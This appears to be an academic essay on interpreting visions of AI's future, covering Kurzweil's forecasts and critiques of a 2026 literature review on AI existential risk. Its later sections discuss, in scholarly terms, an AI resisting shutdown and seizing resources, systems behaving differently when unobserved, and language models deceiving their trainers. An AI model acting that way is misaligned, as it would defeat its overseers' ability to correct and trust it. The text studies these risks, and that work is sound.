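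**Prefiguration** concerns the culture a vision comes from. The analyst collects older stories, images and beliefs on the same theme, asks which hopes and fears the authors took from them and what they left out, and then describes the vision's themes and norms. For example, visions of human enhancement usually assume that a person is a kind of machine that engineers can upgrade, which is only one of many ideas of what a human is.

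Older ideas can also draw attention away from what a technology is doing. Mehnert cites the British writer Richard Barbrook, who found that people in the 1950s already saw computers as future thinking machines. IBM announced in 1961 that it would give top priority to artificial consciousness, while its computers were used mainly in weapons systems. Barbrook argues that the hope of a conscious machine helped legitimize research on smarter weapons.

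This stage also covers what Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim call sociotechnical imaginaries, which are visions of a desirable future, attainable through technology, that are collectively held and supported by institutions. They compared nuclear policy in the United States and South Korea. After the Three Mile Island accident, the American government saw itself as a responsible regulator that contained a dangerous technology, whereas the Korean government saw nuclear power as a way to build up the nation.

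**Configuration** concerns how the authors put the vision together. The analyst collects the texts, films, diagrams and prototypes, and examines their medium, genre, metaphors and storyline to explain how the form affects the message. A writer can say that everyone will be happy in the future, but a film-maker has to show what happiness looks like and what causes it. Science fiction needs conflict, which is one reason its technologies so often turn out badly. Even the phrase "emerging technology" is a metaphor, an example Mehnert takes from Alfred Nordmann, who compares the image to a rising tide. People who think of a technology this way ask when it will arrive, and tend to forget to ask whether or why it will.

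**Refiguration** concerns the vision's effects once people have received it. To describe its influence, the analyst looks for reactions, alliances, funding decisions and changes in the meaning of words. Visions often include roles for people, such as the investor who must act now or the regulator who stands in the way, and those who dislike their role have to object publicly. That influence becomes part of the background for the next vision, which is why Mehnert calls the process a circle, or more exactly a spiral.

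His main example is mind uploading, or transferring a person's mind to a computer. Novels and films had made the idea familiar since the 1980s. The start-up Nectome later announced a plan to scan people's brains so that their minds could be revived on a computer. The procedure would have killed the customer, and Nectome soon withdrew its claims. Mehnert thinks the company could announce such a plan partly because science fiction had made it seem normal.

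Mehnert does not prescribe a fixed method for any stage of his circle, because he thinks using one method for all visions would oversimplify them. Unlike Grunwald's evaluation, the circle has no stage at which the analyst checks whether the vision could come true. Mehnert treats plausibility as something people negotiate, and validity as something they ascribe to a vision.

He supports this with Moore's law, the expectation that a chip's computing power doubles about every two years. Following Harro van Lente and Arie Rip, he calls it a self-fulfilling prophecy. Each manufacturer kept investing because it expected its rivals to and could not risk falling behind. This is probably part of why the law held, but shared belief was not enough by itself. Chipmakers also expected and planned for rising clock speeds, but these levelled off around 2005 because the chips got too hot.

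### Questions for a toolbox

Sand (2023), in *The Questions of Hermeneutic TA*, argues that interpretation is compatible with TA's commitment to giving policymakers useful advice. He then uses two cases, nanotechnology and "Slaughterbots", to develop a list of questions that assessors can ask about other visions. The questions concern a narrative's origins and its guise, the form in which it reaches people. He regards the list as a step towards a toolbox.

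*Slaughterbots* is a short film that the computer scientist Stuart Russell made in 2017 with the Future of Life Institute, an organization that campaigns on risks from AI. It opens like a product launch, with a businessman on stage presenting a palm-sized drone that recognizes a person's face and kills them. Later, swarms of these drones murder politicians and students. An analysis of the film's origins would note that its makers wanted a ban on autonomous weapons, and an analysis of its guise would note that the product launch makes the weapon look finished and ready to order. It would help a parliament to know both before watching the film.

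The chapter is from the collection *Hermeneutics, History, and Technology* (Grunwald, Nordmann and Sand, 2023). Its publisher says that interpreting projects and prototypes also allows normative assessments of what their makers promise. This seems right for values, because an assessor who knows what kind of life is recommended in a vision can argue about whether that life is good without knowing whether the vision will come true.

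In *Visioneering Socio-Technical Innovations*, Sand and Schneider (2017) ask a shorter set of questions: who makes a vision, how, and what results. "Visioneering" is the historian Patrick McCray's word for developing a broad vision of a future radically changed by technology, doing research and engineering to advance it, and promoting it to the public and policymakers. McCray's examples are Drexler and O'Neill, and Sand and Schneider add Ray Kurzweil.

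### Kurzweil's argument, taken apart

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Kurzweil predicted that computers would overtake human intelligence early in the twenty-first century, that people would merge with them, and that the nature of mortality would change. Sand and Schneider discuss his position, salesmanship and reception in the introduction to a journal issue, but say little about how his argument works. The breakdown of his argument below, including the sorting into steps, illustrates the method and does not report their findings.

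Kurzweil relies on his "law of accelerating returns". He holds that in evolution, and in technology as its continuation, each advance helps to produce the next, so the intervals between advances keep shrinking. For computers, his evidence is a chart of almost fifty twentieth-century calculating machines. It shows how much computation a given sum of money could buy, and how that amount grew through five successive kinds of hardware, from electromechanical calculators to integrated circuits.

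He then compares computers with the brain. He assumes 100 billion neurons with about 1,000 connections each, and 200 calculations per second at every connection, which gives 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. He estimates that $2,000 bought about 2 × 10⁹ calculations per second in 1997. The brain was therefore ten million times faster, or about 23 doublings ahead. At one doubling a year, affordable hardware would match it around 2020.

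Sorted by Grunwald's kinds of ingredient, the argument contains:

- established knowledge: the past fall in the price of computing, and roughly how many neurons a brain has;
- a supported estimate: the number of calculations per second that would match the brain;
- assumed continuities: the price keeps falling at the same rate or faster, and a new kind of hardware takes over whenever an old one reaches its limits;
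- ad hoc assumptions: scanning brains will supply the missing software, and a machine that computes what a brain computes will also be conscious;
- values: more intelligence and a longer life are good, and little of importance goes missing if people leave their bodies behind;
- speculation: nanobots in the bloodstream, and people who exist as software.

The analyst still has to find out which of these ingredients the conclusion depends on most. If Kurzweil's figure for the brain is too low by a factor of a thousand, correcting it adds only ten doublings, and the date moves from 2020 to 2030. If instead each doubling takes two years, the original 23 doublings take 46 years, and the date moves to 2043. The assumed continuity therefore matters more than the estimate, although the estimate looks much shakier.

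No similar calculation is possible for the assumptions about software and consciousness. In his review of the book, the philosopher John Searle challenged the assumption about consciousness, arguing that a computer that manipulates symbols need not understand anything, however fast it is. This objection matters much more for uploading, where people hope to be conscious afterwards, than for AGI, since a machine could outdo people at intellectual tasks without being conscious. An assessor should therefore treat uploading and AGI as separate visions, even though Kurzweil presents them as one.

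Sand and Schneider also complain that Kurzweil constantly confuses computation, intelligence and consciousness. They say that he makes factual mistakes about the history of computing and that many of his predictions failed, but they don't list the mistakes or the failed predictions, so readers can't check these claims. They published their evaluation in March 2017, a few months before researchers at Google described the transformer, the design behind today's large language models. Like the vision it assesses, their evaluation reflects its time, and an assessor in 2026 would have to redo it.

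### His picture of the human being, and how he presents it

For Kurzweil, a person is a pattern of information that runs on a brain and could run on something else. At the prefiguration stage, an analyst would connect this idea with much older hopes. Mehnert sees the human need for immortality behind corporate visions of uploading, and quotes the neuroscientist Sebastian Seung as saying that "heaven is a really powerful computer". The connection is plausible, but comparing ideas doesn't show that the wish for immortality led Kurzweil to his conclusions. He could have reached the hardware forecast without it.

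Kurzweil describes life in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099 in separate chapters, and ends many chapters with a dialogue between himself and Molly, an imaginary reader who lives into the later decades and changes along with the technology. A timeline at the back of the book starts with the origin of the universe and continues into the future, listing past events and his predictions together without a break. An analyst of configuration would say that this layout makes the predictions look more certain than the argument does.

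Sand and Schneider also notice that Kurzweil sometimes calls the development inexorable and sometimes writes as if people have to choose it, for example when he says of nanobots that there is "a clear incentive to go down this path". They conclude that he advertises the future as well as describing it.

Mehnert recommends Nordmann's remedy for this kind of writing, which is to drop the future tense and say that one is imagining a different world, as a traveller might describe another country. Readers can then discuss whether they would want to live there without first deciding how likely it is. This works well for uploading but badly for the claim that machines will soon outdo people at most intellectual work, because a ministry of labour needs to know when that will happen.

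### Kurzweil's position and reception

Besides writing, Kurzweil had built a reading machine for blind people in the 1970s and founded several companies. Sand and Schneider report that the philosopher Colin McGinn asked in his review whether the idea of machines taking over was a clever marketing ploy for an AI industry hungry for investment. They call the question legitimate, given Kurzweil's businesses and his senior engineering post at Google.

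The businesses are relevant, but Kurzweil's job at Google is weak evidence about the book's purpose, because he started it in December 2012, almost fourteen years after publication. The job fits better under reception, as a sign of how respectable his ideas had become.

Sand and Schneider also ask whether visioneers are responsible for the effects of their visions. They doubt that anyone could trace, say, a decline in social warmth to a single visioneer, because so many people take part in an innovation. One of the two has therefore suggested judging visioneers by traits such as creativity and eagerness. This avoids having to trace effects, but a visioneer with a bad argument can do more damage if he is eager.

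Sand and Schneider say that the book briefly created an AI "hype" and had enormous effects on society. They mention reviews by McGinn, Searle and Diane Proudfoot, all critical. Reviews by eminent philosophers show that educated readers noticed the book, but they are not enough to show that it caused a wave of interest, since the roboticist Hans Moravec published a book with a similar message in the same period and the internet boom was making all kinds of claims about computers popular.

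Some of the book's influence is easier to trace. Joy wrote that Kurzweil had given him part of the manuscript before publication, and he quoted from the book in his *Wired* essay. The book was hopeful, but it helped prompt one of the best-known warnings against the same technologies. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, has said in interviews that reading the book in the early 2000s helped convince him that human-level AI could arrive in the late 2020s. Kurzweil also based his 2005 vision of the singularity on the same law of accelerating returns. In that version, machine intelligence is a billion times greater than the intelligence of all humanity when the singularity arrives.

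Legg was persuaded mainly by the argument that computing power and data would keep growing exponentially, a claim that other people can test with measurements. A purely cultural reading of his case would miss that a vision can spread because some readers check part of the argument and find it convincing, as well as because it appeals to old hopes.

In the management step, an adviser to a parliament could recommend treating the parts of the vision separately. She could ask for regular measurements of computing costs and AI capabilities. She could propose a public debate on the idea of people as software and what kind of life is worth wanting. Frey and Schneider would probably go further. They complain that digital industries keep announcing revolutions while leaving the economic order as it is, so they might work with trade unions on a vision in which employees decide how their firms use AI.

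### People who describe themselves as machines

Grunwald is interested in the same picture of the human being. In *Der unterlegene Mensch* ("the inferior human", 2018), a book for general readers about algorithms, AI and robots, he discusses the fear that people are losing a contest with their own technology. He objects that people and companies create digitalization for their own purposes, which others can dispute, so it isn't a natural event. He also warns against describing human beings in the vocabulary of machines, because people who think of themselves as devices for processing data have accepted a standard by which a computer will beat them.

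Grunwald had earlier discussed whether robots can plan, partly as a question about what people mean by the word. An engineer who says that a robot plans its route is using a convenient expression. The problem arises when someone concludes that a person who plans her life is doing the same thing. In 2021 Grunwald edited *Wer bist du, Mensch?* ("who are you, human?"), a volume on how scientific and technical progress changes the way people understand themselves. His remark to Frigo that AI only calculates is part of the same line of thought.

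Mehnert describes a similar shift in the meaning of "mind". Philosophers and religious thinkers used to define it, but in the debate on neurotechnology it increasingly means what instruments can measure, and people ignore the rest.

Interpretation is most useful here, because the way people talk about themselves is a fact about the present, whatever AI becomes. But Grunwald's warning includes the empirical claim that describing people in machine terms changes how they see and treat one another, and examples of such language do not establish it. To test it, researchers would have to compare people who use such language with people who don't. The warning also covers only part of the fear, since a translator can lose her work to a language model even if she has a rich, unmechanical view of human nature.

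### AI apocalypticism

The anthropologist Beth Singler did fieldwork, online and in person, among transhumanists and groups concerned with superintelligence and the singularity. She drew on it for a 2019 article in the religion and science journal *Zygon* about existential hope and despair in AI apocalypticism and transhumanism. "Apocalypticism" here means the expectation that the present world will soon end or change completely. Singler found both hope and despair, and describes the optimism at a transhumanist event and the anxiety around a thought experiment called Roko's Basilisk.

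A user named Roko posted the thought experiment in 2010 on LessWrong, a forum on rationality and AI. Roughly, a future superintelligence might want to have existed sooner, and so might punish everyone who knew it was possible but didn't help build it. Anyone who learns of the idea therefore becomes a possible victim. Some readers reported distress. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the forum's founder, deleted the post and banned discussion of it for several years. Singler compares the idea to religious reasoning such as Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because the possible punishment for unbelief is infinite.

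Her fieldwork provides evidence of what readers do with a vision and how it makes them feel, which an analyst can't get from Kurzweil's book. This evidence concerns what Mehnert calls refiguration. The groups she observed were small and self-selected, so we can learn little from them about the wider public or about most researchers who worry about AI.

The comparison with religion is also easy to misuse. The religious studies scholar Robert Geraci argued in *Apocalyptic AI* (2010) that Kurzweil and Moravec repeat the pattern of Jewish and Christian apocalypses, in which believers leave a corrupt world for a perfect one and receive new bodies. Many of the parallels are striking, but they don't show that the predictions are wrong. If a hydrologist warns of a flood, the town has to check her measurements even though she resembles Noah. A religious pattern gives us a reason to look for wishful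 or fearful thinking in an argument, but we still have to show that it is there.

### Telling a good reading from a bad one

Sand and Schneider read Kurzweil as a promoter, Geraci reads him as an heir to the apocalyptic prophets, and Mehnert places his ideas among visions that treat the mind as a machine. These readings are compatible, since Kurzweil can fit all three descriptions. But a policymaker who commissioned only one would get a rather different idea of what the vision is about depending on which one it was, and none of the readings shows what a second interpreter with the same question would have found.

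Interpreters come into real conflict when they make claims about causes, and a case study can settle some of these conflicts. Sand and Schneider summarize an example by the sociologist Sabine Pfeiffer, who studied "Industry 4.0," a German vision of networked, automated factories. She traced the discourse to the economic crisis of 2009 and to a strategic agenda of business leaders and politicians, whereas the usual account credits three engineers with inventing the vision in response to new technology. Other researchers can check her account against the same documents.

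The programme offers some scattered criteria for readings that are not about causes. Grunwald and Frigo record Grunwald's demand that others be able to trace an assessor's reasoning. Frey and Schneider ask analysts to disclose their values. Lösch and colleagues require that the method suit the object, that the analyst study the use of a vision as well as its content, and that TA researchers examine their own scenarios in the same way. Mehnert wants the analyst to consider what a vision leaves out.

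By these criteria, a reading of Kurzweil would be bad if it ignored his readers or hid the analyst's dislike of Silicon Valley. The criteria are much less help in choosing between two careful, transparent readings that disagree. Content analysts partly solve this problem by having two people code the same passages independently and reporting how often they agree, a check that Mehnert's framework lacks. Assessors could do the same with some of Grunwald's questions, for example by having two people separately list the hidden premises of *The Age of Spiritual Machines* and compare their lists. Agreement would not prove them right, since both might share the same blind spot, but strong disagreement would give their clients reason for caution.

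Even perfect agreement would not show whether the vision is true. Kurzweil's career, his dialogues with Molly, the reviews and Joy's alarm would be the same whether AGI arrives in 2029 or never. Only evaluating his premises can help determine which is more likely, and for that the assessor has to consult people who measure hardware and test AI systems.

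## A literature review of AI existential risk

A case study of Kurzweil can explain how one author builds a vision, but not whether others who write about AI's distant future argue the same way. *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026) applies vision assessment to 81 academic publications on existential risk from AI to find the unstated assumptions that make such a catastrophe seem plausible. The review came from ITAS's project *Uncontrollable artificial intelligence*, which ran in 2024 and 2025 with funding from the German research ministry and also included plans for a survey of experts.

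The reviewers had a political reason for doing this. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, and the Center for AI Safety published a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated that warning to the European Parliament a few months later. The reviewers wanted to know whether regulators should take such futures seriously or regard them as what the historian David Brock calls "wishful worries", problems that would be nice to have compared with the ones we have.

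"A literature review of AI existential risk" justifies its interpretive method by arguing that there are too many possible AI futures to reduce to a few scenarios, which is the situation Grunwald's mode 3 is for. But whether regulators should take a catastrophe seriously also depends on the future, and we can only learn about the present from mode 3.

### How they chose and read the papers

Bareis and colleagues searched two large academic databases, Scopus and Web of Science, on 27 September 2024. They looked for texts that combined "artificial intelligence" or "AI" with "existential risk", "catastrophic risk" or "human extinction", or that mentioned uncontrollable or rogue AI. They found 233 results, or 188 without duplicates. They kept 110 after reading the abstracts, then dropped 29 of those after reading the full texts. To be included, a paper had to be in English and mainly about existential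 risk, particularly the role of AI in it.

At least two of the three reviewers read each of the 81 remaining papers and filled in a coding sheet. They recorded how each paper defines AI and links it to existential risk, how it treats time and probability, and which material, economic and political conditions it discusses. They also noted metaphors, exaggerations and omissions.

Having two readers for each paper is an improvement on most case studies, in which one interpreter works alone. But the reviewers do not report how often the two readers agreed, and they give hardly any counts. They write "many" or "a considerable proportion", so we can't tell whether they mean twenty papers or sixty. They did publish the *Full list of literature corpus* (2025), so someone else could count, but that person would have to check the review's citations, because some reference numbers lead to the wrong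 paper. The review also credits AI's success at the board game Go to Aleph Alpha, a German company, instead of DeepMind's program AlphaGo.

### AI as a rival

Many of the papers define AI by comparing it with people. They start from Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation, and treat victories at chess, the quiz show *Jeopardy!* and Go as steps towards overtaking humanity. Bareis and colleagues object that a program able to win a closed game may be useless elsewhere. They also think that authors who measure people and machines by the same engineering functions end up describing people as machines, a worry Grunwald shares.

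They find the same rivalry in the name of "Humanity's Last Exam", a 2025 test of very hard academic questions. Its makers had first called it "Humanity's Last Stand", then chose the milder but still dramatic name.

The objection to games is sound, but an argument about losing control of AI needs some comparison with people, because whether we could stop a system depends on how its abilities compare with ours. The philosopher Leonard Dung, whose work is in the corpus, writes that a dangerous system would presumably have to be better than humans in strategically important areas such as planning, persuasion and hacking. He isn't describing computers as people, just as someone who says that a car is faster than a runner isn't describing the car as a person.

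### AI as a conscious being

The reviewers' complaint about consciousness is better supported. Beltramini defines intelligent machines as sentient ones. Harvey expects AI to develop motivations once it becomes aware of its own mortality. Saavedra-Rivano divides the future into periods before and after machines acquire self-consciousness, while granting that this may never happen. According to Bareis and colleagues, such writers seldom explain why more computation should produce consciousness, and they tend to switch at this point from discussing AI to discussing AGI or the singularity, without defining either.

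However, the best-known argument for existential risk does not mention consciousness at all. It combines two claims:

1. A system can have almost any level of intelligence together with almost any final goal. Bostrom calls this the orthogonality thesis.
2. Whatever its final goal is, a system will usually achieve more of it if it stays switched on and gets more resources. This is the instrumental convergence thesis.

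A very capable system with a badly chosen goal would have a reason to resist being switched off and to take what people need to live. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) illustrates this argument with Bostrom's standard example, an AI that is told to make paperclips and fills the world with them, leaving no people. The example does not depend on whether the AI enjoys making paperclips.

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon have objected that this argument uses "intelligence" in two senses. They say the prediction of superintelligence concerns general intelligence, which might include the ability to reflect on one's goals, whereas the orthogonality thesis concerns instrumental intelligence, or skill at achieving goals. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both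 parts of the argument. The dispute is about what intelligence includes, and neither position requires a machine with feelings.

Other writers explicitly set aside the question of consciousness. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which makes a legal case for regulating AI, treats sentience as "completely irrelevant to the potential danger". *Why They Disagree* (2025) breaks people's opinions on AI risk into chains of reasoning. Four speakers in the study start from the premise that a superintelligent AI need not be conscious and conclude that we may fail to understand it.

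The reviewers' category is also too broad because it groups consciousness and sentience with "awareness" and "autonomy", which can refer to things researchers observe from outside. For example, safety researchers study "situational awareness" by testing whether a model can report facts about itself and tell a test from real use. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that a system with no inner life could still behave well while people are watching and differently when they aren't.

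Two papers give some support to the reviewers' view that the two subjects belong together. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) finds that the boundaries between AGI, superintelligence and artificial consciousness are fluid, and that concern about existential risk is strongly related to all three. *Qualiaphobic artificial neural networks (and why to build them)* (2026) offers a reason why consciousness might matter. It presents as neglected the risk that an AI that believes it is conscious could decide that its own welfare outweighs ours and kill people on moral grounds. But the harm in this scenario comes from the AI's belief that it is conscious, which could be false.

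The reviewers have therefore found a weakness in part of the literature, but the main argument does not depend on any claim about consciousness.

### What people mean by AGI

Bareis and colleagues suggest that AGI is a mindset rather than a theory, and connect it with a strong belief that AI will attain mental states that equal or surpass ours. The only similar earlier study they name, *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024), examined a smaller set of influential definitions of AGI and human-level AI, and reached a rather different conclusion about what believers in AGI have in common.

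They argue that "intelligence" is a thick concept, meaning that it describes and evaluates at the same time, as "healthy" does. Anyone who defines AGI must therefore decide which abilities are worth having, and the definitions differ a lot:

- OpenAI's charter refers to systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, which gives less weight to other kinds of work.
- Steve Wozniak, a founder of Apple, proposed that a machine should be able to enter an average American home and make coffee, whereas *Levels of AGI*, a framework by researchers at Google DeepMind, leaves physical tasks out.
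- *Levels of AGI* also counts only what a system can do, so consciousness is no part of the definition.
- Bostrom does not require human-like thought or even general intelligence, and he compares machines with the combined abilities of humanity as well as with one person.
- Most of these writers treat intelligence as skill at reaching given goals, although one could also include the ability to judge which goals are worthwhile.

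Blili-Hamelin and colleagues warn that sceptics may take the idea of AGI to be more uniform than it is. The reviewers cite their paper approvingly but make roughly this mistake. A researcher who uses the definition in *Levels of AGI* makes no claim about machine consciousness, so criticism of such claims doesn't apply to her.

The argument of *Unsocial Intelligence* is also limited, because although values affect which definition of AGI we choose, a prediction that uses the chosen definition can still be true or false. If a labour ministry adopts OpenAI's definition and asks whether machines will do most paid work better than people by 2035, nobody's values will settle the answer. The three authors could reply that what people choose to measure influences what they build, which is plausible and a good reason to involve more people in the choice.

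They do want that, and they don't think it would be enough for experts to disclose their assumptions. They mention the UN's climate panel, where developed countries supplied 89% of the government reviews of a summary for policymakers. Publishing how the panel makes its choices does little for people who lack the training to suggest alternatives. Frey and Schneider also ask assessors who reshape visions to be transparent, so the same doubt applies to their proposal.

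### Dates and probabilities

Predictions with dates and percentages are very common in the corpus. Several papers cite a 2016 survey in which AI researchers gave human-level AI a 50% chance by 2061. Dung argues that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100. In a 2019 article, Alexey Turchin put the chance of AGI within a few years at 5%. According to the reviewers, Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini think that AI agents built on language models could reduce the risk of catastrophe to about 0.05%.

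Bareis and colleagues say that such figures carry an aura of objectivity, and call them "technologies of distance", a phrase from the historian Theodore Porter. Numbers make an author look like an expert who can calculate the future, and a claim that some measure would reduce the risk by a certain percentage implies that somebody should take it. Readers may well react this way, but the review covers only texts, so it cannot establish a psychological effect.

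Numerical forecasts also have the advantage of being clearer and easier to check. If Turchin had written that AGI was "conceivable" within a few years, readers could not have known how likely he thought it was, whereas a forecaster who assigns probabilities to many events builds a record that others can score. But the figures are often weak because there are no past AI catastrophes to calculate from. Some researchers who take the risk seriously admit this, and *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* also warns that the data are scarce and that a number can hardly capture such a complicated threat.

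The reviewers apply a similar criticism to the idea of a sudden loss of control. They quote a 2019 article by Émile Torres, who thought AGI might be only a "momentary flash" on the way to superintelligence. (Torres has since become a prominent critic of the existential-risk movement.) Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued that clear signs of AGI may appear only in the last two years before it arrives. The reviewers think that such stories create pressure to act before it is too late without making clear which warning signs to look for.

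One of the reviewers' examples is misleading. They write that Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky, in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, regard an unprecedented new idea as more important for advanced AI than hardware. But the book is a debate, and Hanson spends much of it arguing that progress will come from many small innovations spread across many groups. The reviewers wanted to see disagreement about sudden change, and this book contains it.

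### Thorstad's case against explosive growth

The corpus contains a detailed attack on the idea of sudden growth, Thorstad's (2024) *Against the singularity hypothesis*. Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that machines could approach human intelligence, but denies that we have good reason to expect them to improve themselves so fast that they soon exceed us by several orders of magnitude.

Bostrom's version of the explosion shows how much growth this involves. He divides the effort that goes into improving a system by what he calls recalcitrance, the amount of effort needed for one more unit of intelligence. Suppose that people contribute a constant effort c, that the system contributes an effort equal to its own intelligence I, and that recalcitrance is 1/I, so that improvement gets easier as the system gets smarter. Then

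dI/dt = (c + I) × I.

While people do nearly all the work of improving the system, its intelligence grows exponentially, and Bostrom assumes it doubles every 18 months. Once the machine contributes as much as the people do, its intelligence doubles in 7.5 months and grows a thousandfold in just under 18, and at 18 months the formula gives infinity. If recalcitrance, the difficulty of improving the system, stayed constant instead, growth would only be exponential. If it rose in proportion to intelligence, growth would end up roughly linear. The speed of growth therefore depends mostly on whether improvement gets easier or harder.

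Thorstad has five reasons for doubting that growth would stay so fast:

- Claims of such extreme growth are improbable to begin with, and so need very strong evidence.
- Good ideas get harder to find. In the 1950s a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States, but by the 2000s it produced less than one.
- One bottleneck is enough to slow everything down. If nine-tenths of a process can become instantaneous but the last tenth can't change, the whole process gets at most ten times faster.
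- Chips need energy, money and factories, and the smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom.
- Performance rises more slowly than computing power. Exponential increases in computing have produced only linear gains in chess ratings, Go ratings and weather prediction.

As a warning, he also cites a well-known 1960 model that extrapolated world population growth to an infinite number of people in 2026.

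Chalmers, the philosopher who gave the singularity its best-known academic defence, argued that a small advantage in design ability, such as Alan Turing's over an average person, can make the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing of importance. Thorstad replies that this is a single observation from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, and that we can't use it to predict growth after many rounds of improvement.

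Thorstad's answer to Bostrom is less secure. Bostrom assumed that research effort had been roughly constant and inferred from Moore's law that recalcitrance was falling. Thorstad objects that the effort needed to keep chips improving at the same pace rose eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, and concludes that recalcitrance was rising. But recalcitrance is the effort per unit of improvement, not per doubling. The number of transistors on a chip grew more than a millionfold in that period, so the effort per additional transistor fell steeply, only somewhat less than Bostrom assumed. Even at that slightly slower rate of decline, the formula still reaches infinity.

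So the argument depends mainly on Thorstad's other point, that transistors are not intelligence. He notes that the number of transistors on the best chips grew about 33 million times in fifty years, and asks whether anyone believes that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. Probably nobody does, but his evidence for slow growth is chess ratings, and every extra 400 rating points means ten times better odds of winning. A steady rise in rating is therefore an exponential rise in the odds, so whether growth looks linear or explosive depends on the unit. Thorstad invites believers in the singularity to propose a better measure. Until there is an accepted one, neither he nor Bostrom can draw a firm conclusion from the historical curve. Whether AI progress has slowed since he wrote is a separate, measurable question.

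Diminishing returns don't stop growth by themselves. Chips kept improving for decades because companies spent far more on research, and AI systems that do research could increase that effort again. Thorstad knows this, and says some defenders of the singularity already build diminishing returns into their models. He claims only to have put the burden of proof on them, not to have shown that an intelligence explosion is impossible.

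He concludes that without an intelligence explosion, it is harder to explain how a single system could take over the world before others catch up, how it would become powerful enough to destroy humanity, and why we need to act now instead of leaving the problem to better-informed successors. But he acknowledges that philosophers such as Joseph Carlsmith have argued for existential risk without assuming a singularity. He praises the attempt but thinks these arguments need more work.

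### Chips, money and politics

The reviewers' most striking finding is that almost none of the 81 papers discusses the chips, electricity, data centres, investors and government permission that advanced AI requires. The papers portray AI as an autonomous agent that simply gets better. Thorstad is one exception. Another is Dominic Leggett, who compares superintelligence with the capitalist economy. He argues that we have already built a "corporate market machine" that manipulates people better than any human could, and given it the single goal of a return on capital.

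Bareis and colleagues attribute the silence partly to the dominance of technical disciplines and partly to strategic ignorance, the sociological term for avoiding inconvenient knowledge. They think authors can predict a catastrophe more easily if they don't mention what might prevent it. This may be true of some, but the review contains no evidence about their motives. Many of the quoted papers are by philosophers, who often ask what would follow if a machine had certain abilities, and don't examine practical constraints such as the supply of chips.

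Others were studying the resources AI needs. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft report on AI timelines, which circulated among people who worry about existential risk, has long sections on the price of computing and how much companies might spend on it. In August 2024, a month before the database search, the research institute Epoch AI published a study of whether electricity, chip production, data or delays inside the hardware would stop AI from scaling up by 2030. Neither was a journal article. The reviewers note that blogs, books and commentaries dominate this debate, so a search limited to indexed publications was likely to miss much of it.

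The search terms also exclude relevant experiments. In one, presented at a leading machine-learning conference in 2022, a team led by Lauro Langosco trained a game-playing agent to reach a coin that was always at the end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran to the end anyway. It had kept its skills but learned the wrong goal, a small-scale version of the problem described in the main risk argument. Papers like this seldom use the words "existential risk", and even if the search found them, they would be excluded because they are not mainly about it. The review also leaves out books, including Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible*, which set out the case at length. The search was well over a year old when the review appeared, so it missed the experiments from December 2024 onwards in which researchers caught large language models deceiving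 the people training or testing them.

Bareis and colleagues acknowledge that the databases do not cover all publications and "seemingly, not all scientific views in the field", and they suspect that critical authors publish elsewhere. They are probably right about the critics, but many of the strongest arguments on the other side also appeared elsewhere.

### The checklist

The reviewers turned their results into a checklist for analysts, policymakers and academics who come across a claim about AI catastrophe. Shortened, it asks:

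- **Comparison:** Do the authors infer general progress from games and benchmarks? Do they equate human and machine abilities, and with which metaphors?
- **Speculation:** Do they use consciousness or similar criteria to define AI? Do they move from AI to AGI, and what would count as proof that AGI had arrived?
- **Growth and timing:** Do they expect linear, exponential or unpredictable growth? Do they treat catastrophe as something one can calculate, and what is their tone?
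- **Embedding:** Do they discuss economic, material and political conditions, including who owns the technology?
- **Speakers:** Do the authors or their organizations have a personal, financial or political interest in drawing attention to AI?

Carlsmith's 2021 report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* is a fair test because it is influential and outside the corpus. He defines dangerous systems by abilities such as planning and understanding how power works, not by consciousness. He discusses the commercial and competitive reasons why people might deploy unsafe systems, which covers some of the embedding. But he divides the path to catastrophe into six steps, gives each a probability and multiplies them to reach about 5% by 2070. Under the checklist, this would count as a calculated future.

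An analyst who stopped there would miss that the calculation helps people find where they disagree. Carlsmith gives a 40% chance that safe systems of this kind will be much harder to build than unsafe ones that are still attractive to deploy. If a critic who thinks 4% is more reasonable changes that figure, the total falls to about half a percent. Carlsmith's number may be poorly supported, but the checklist has no question about how good the reasons for a number are.

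The checklist is a useful first reading aid, particularly the question of what would prove that AGI had arrived. It would be more useful if analysts also applied it to reassuring claims. Someone who promises that AI will remain a harmless tool may also have a financial interest, ignore politics and rely on an untested theory of the mind.

### Longtermists, Thiel and Andreessen

Answering the checklist's question about speakers requires accurate information about their views, and the review is unreliable on this point. Bareis and colleagues define longtermism as the view that the lives of all possible future people are more valuable than those of people alive today, which implies a duty to maximize total value in the universe. Their source for this definition is a magazine article by Torres.

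William MacAskill, who did most to popularize longtermism, defines it differently in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), as the view that positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. He argues that future people count, that there could be very many of them and that we can make their lives go better. He does not say that a future person matters more than a living one. The review's definition is closer to the conclusion one reaches by adding up trillions of future lives, as Bostrom did in a 2003 paper on "astronomical waste", and many longtermists accept some of those sums. But it is a critic's summary, and it leaves out more modest versions of longtermism.

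Concern about human extinction from AI doesn't depend on longtermism. A person who believes that AI might kill everyone within twenty years has an obvious reason to care, even if she gives no thought to people in the distant future.

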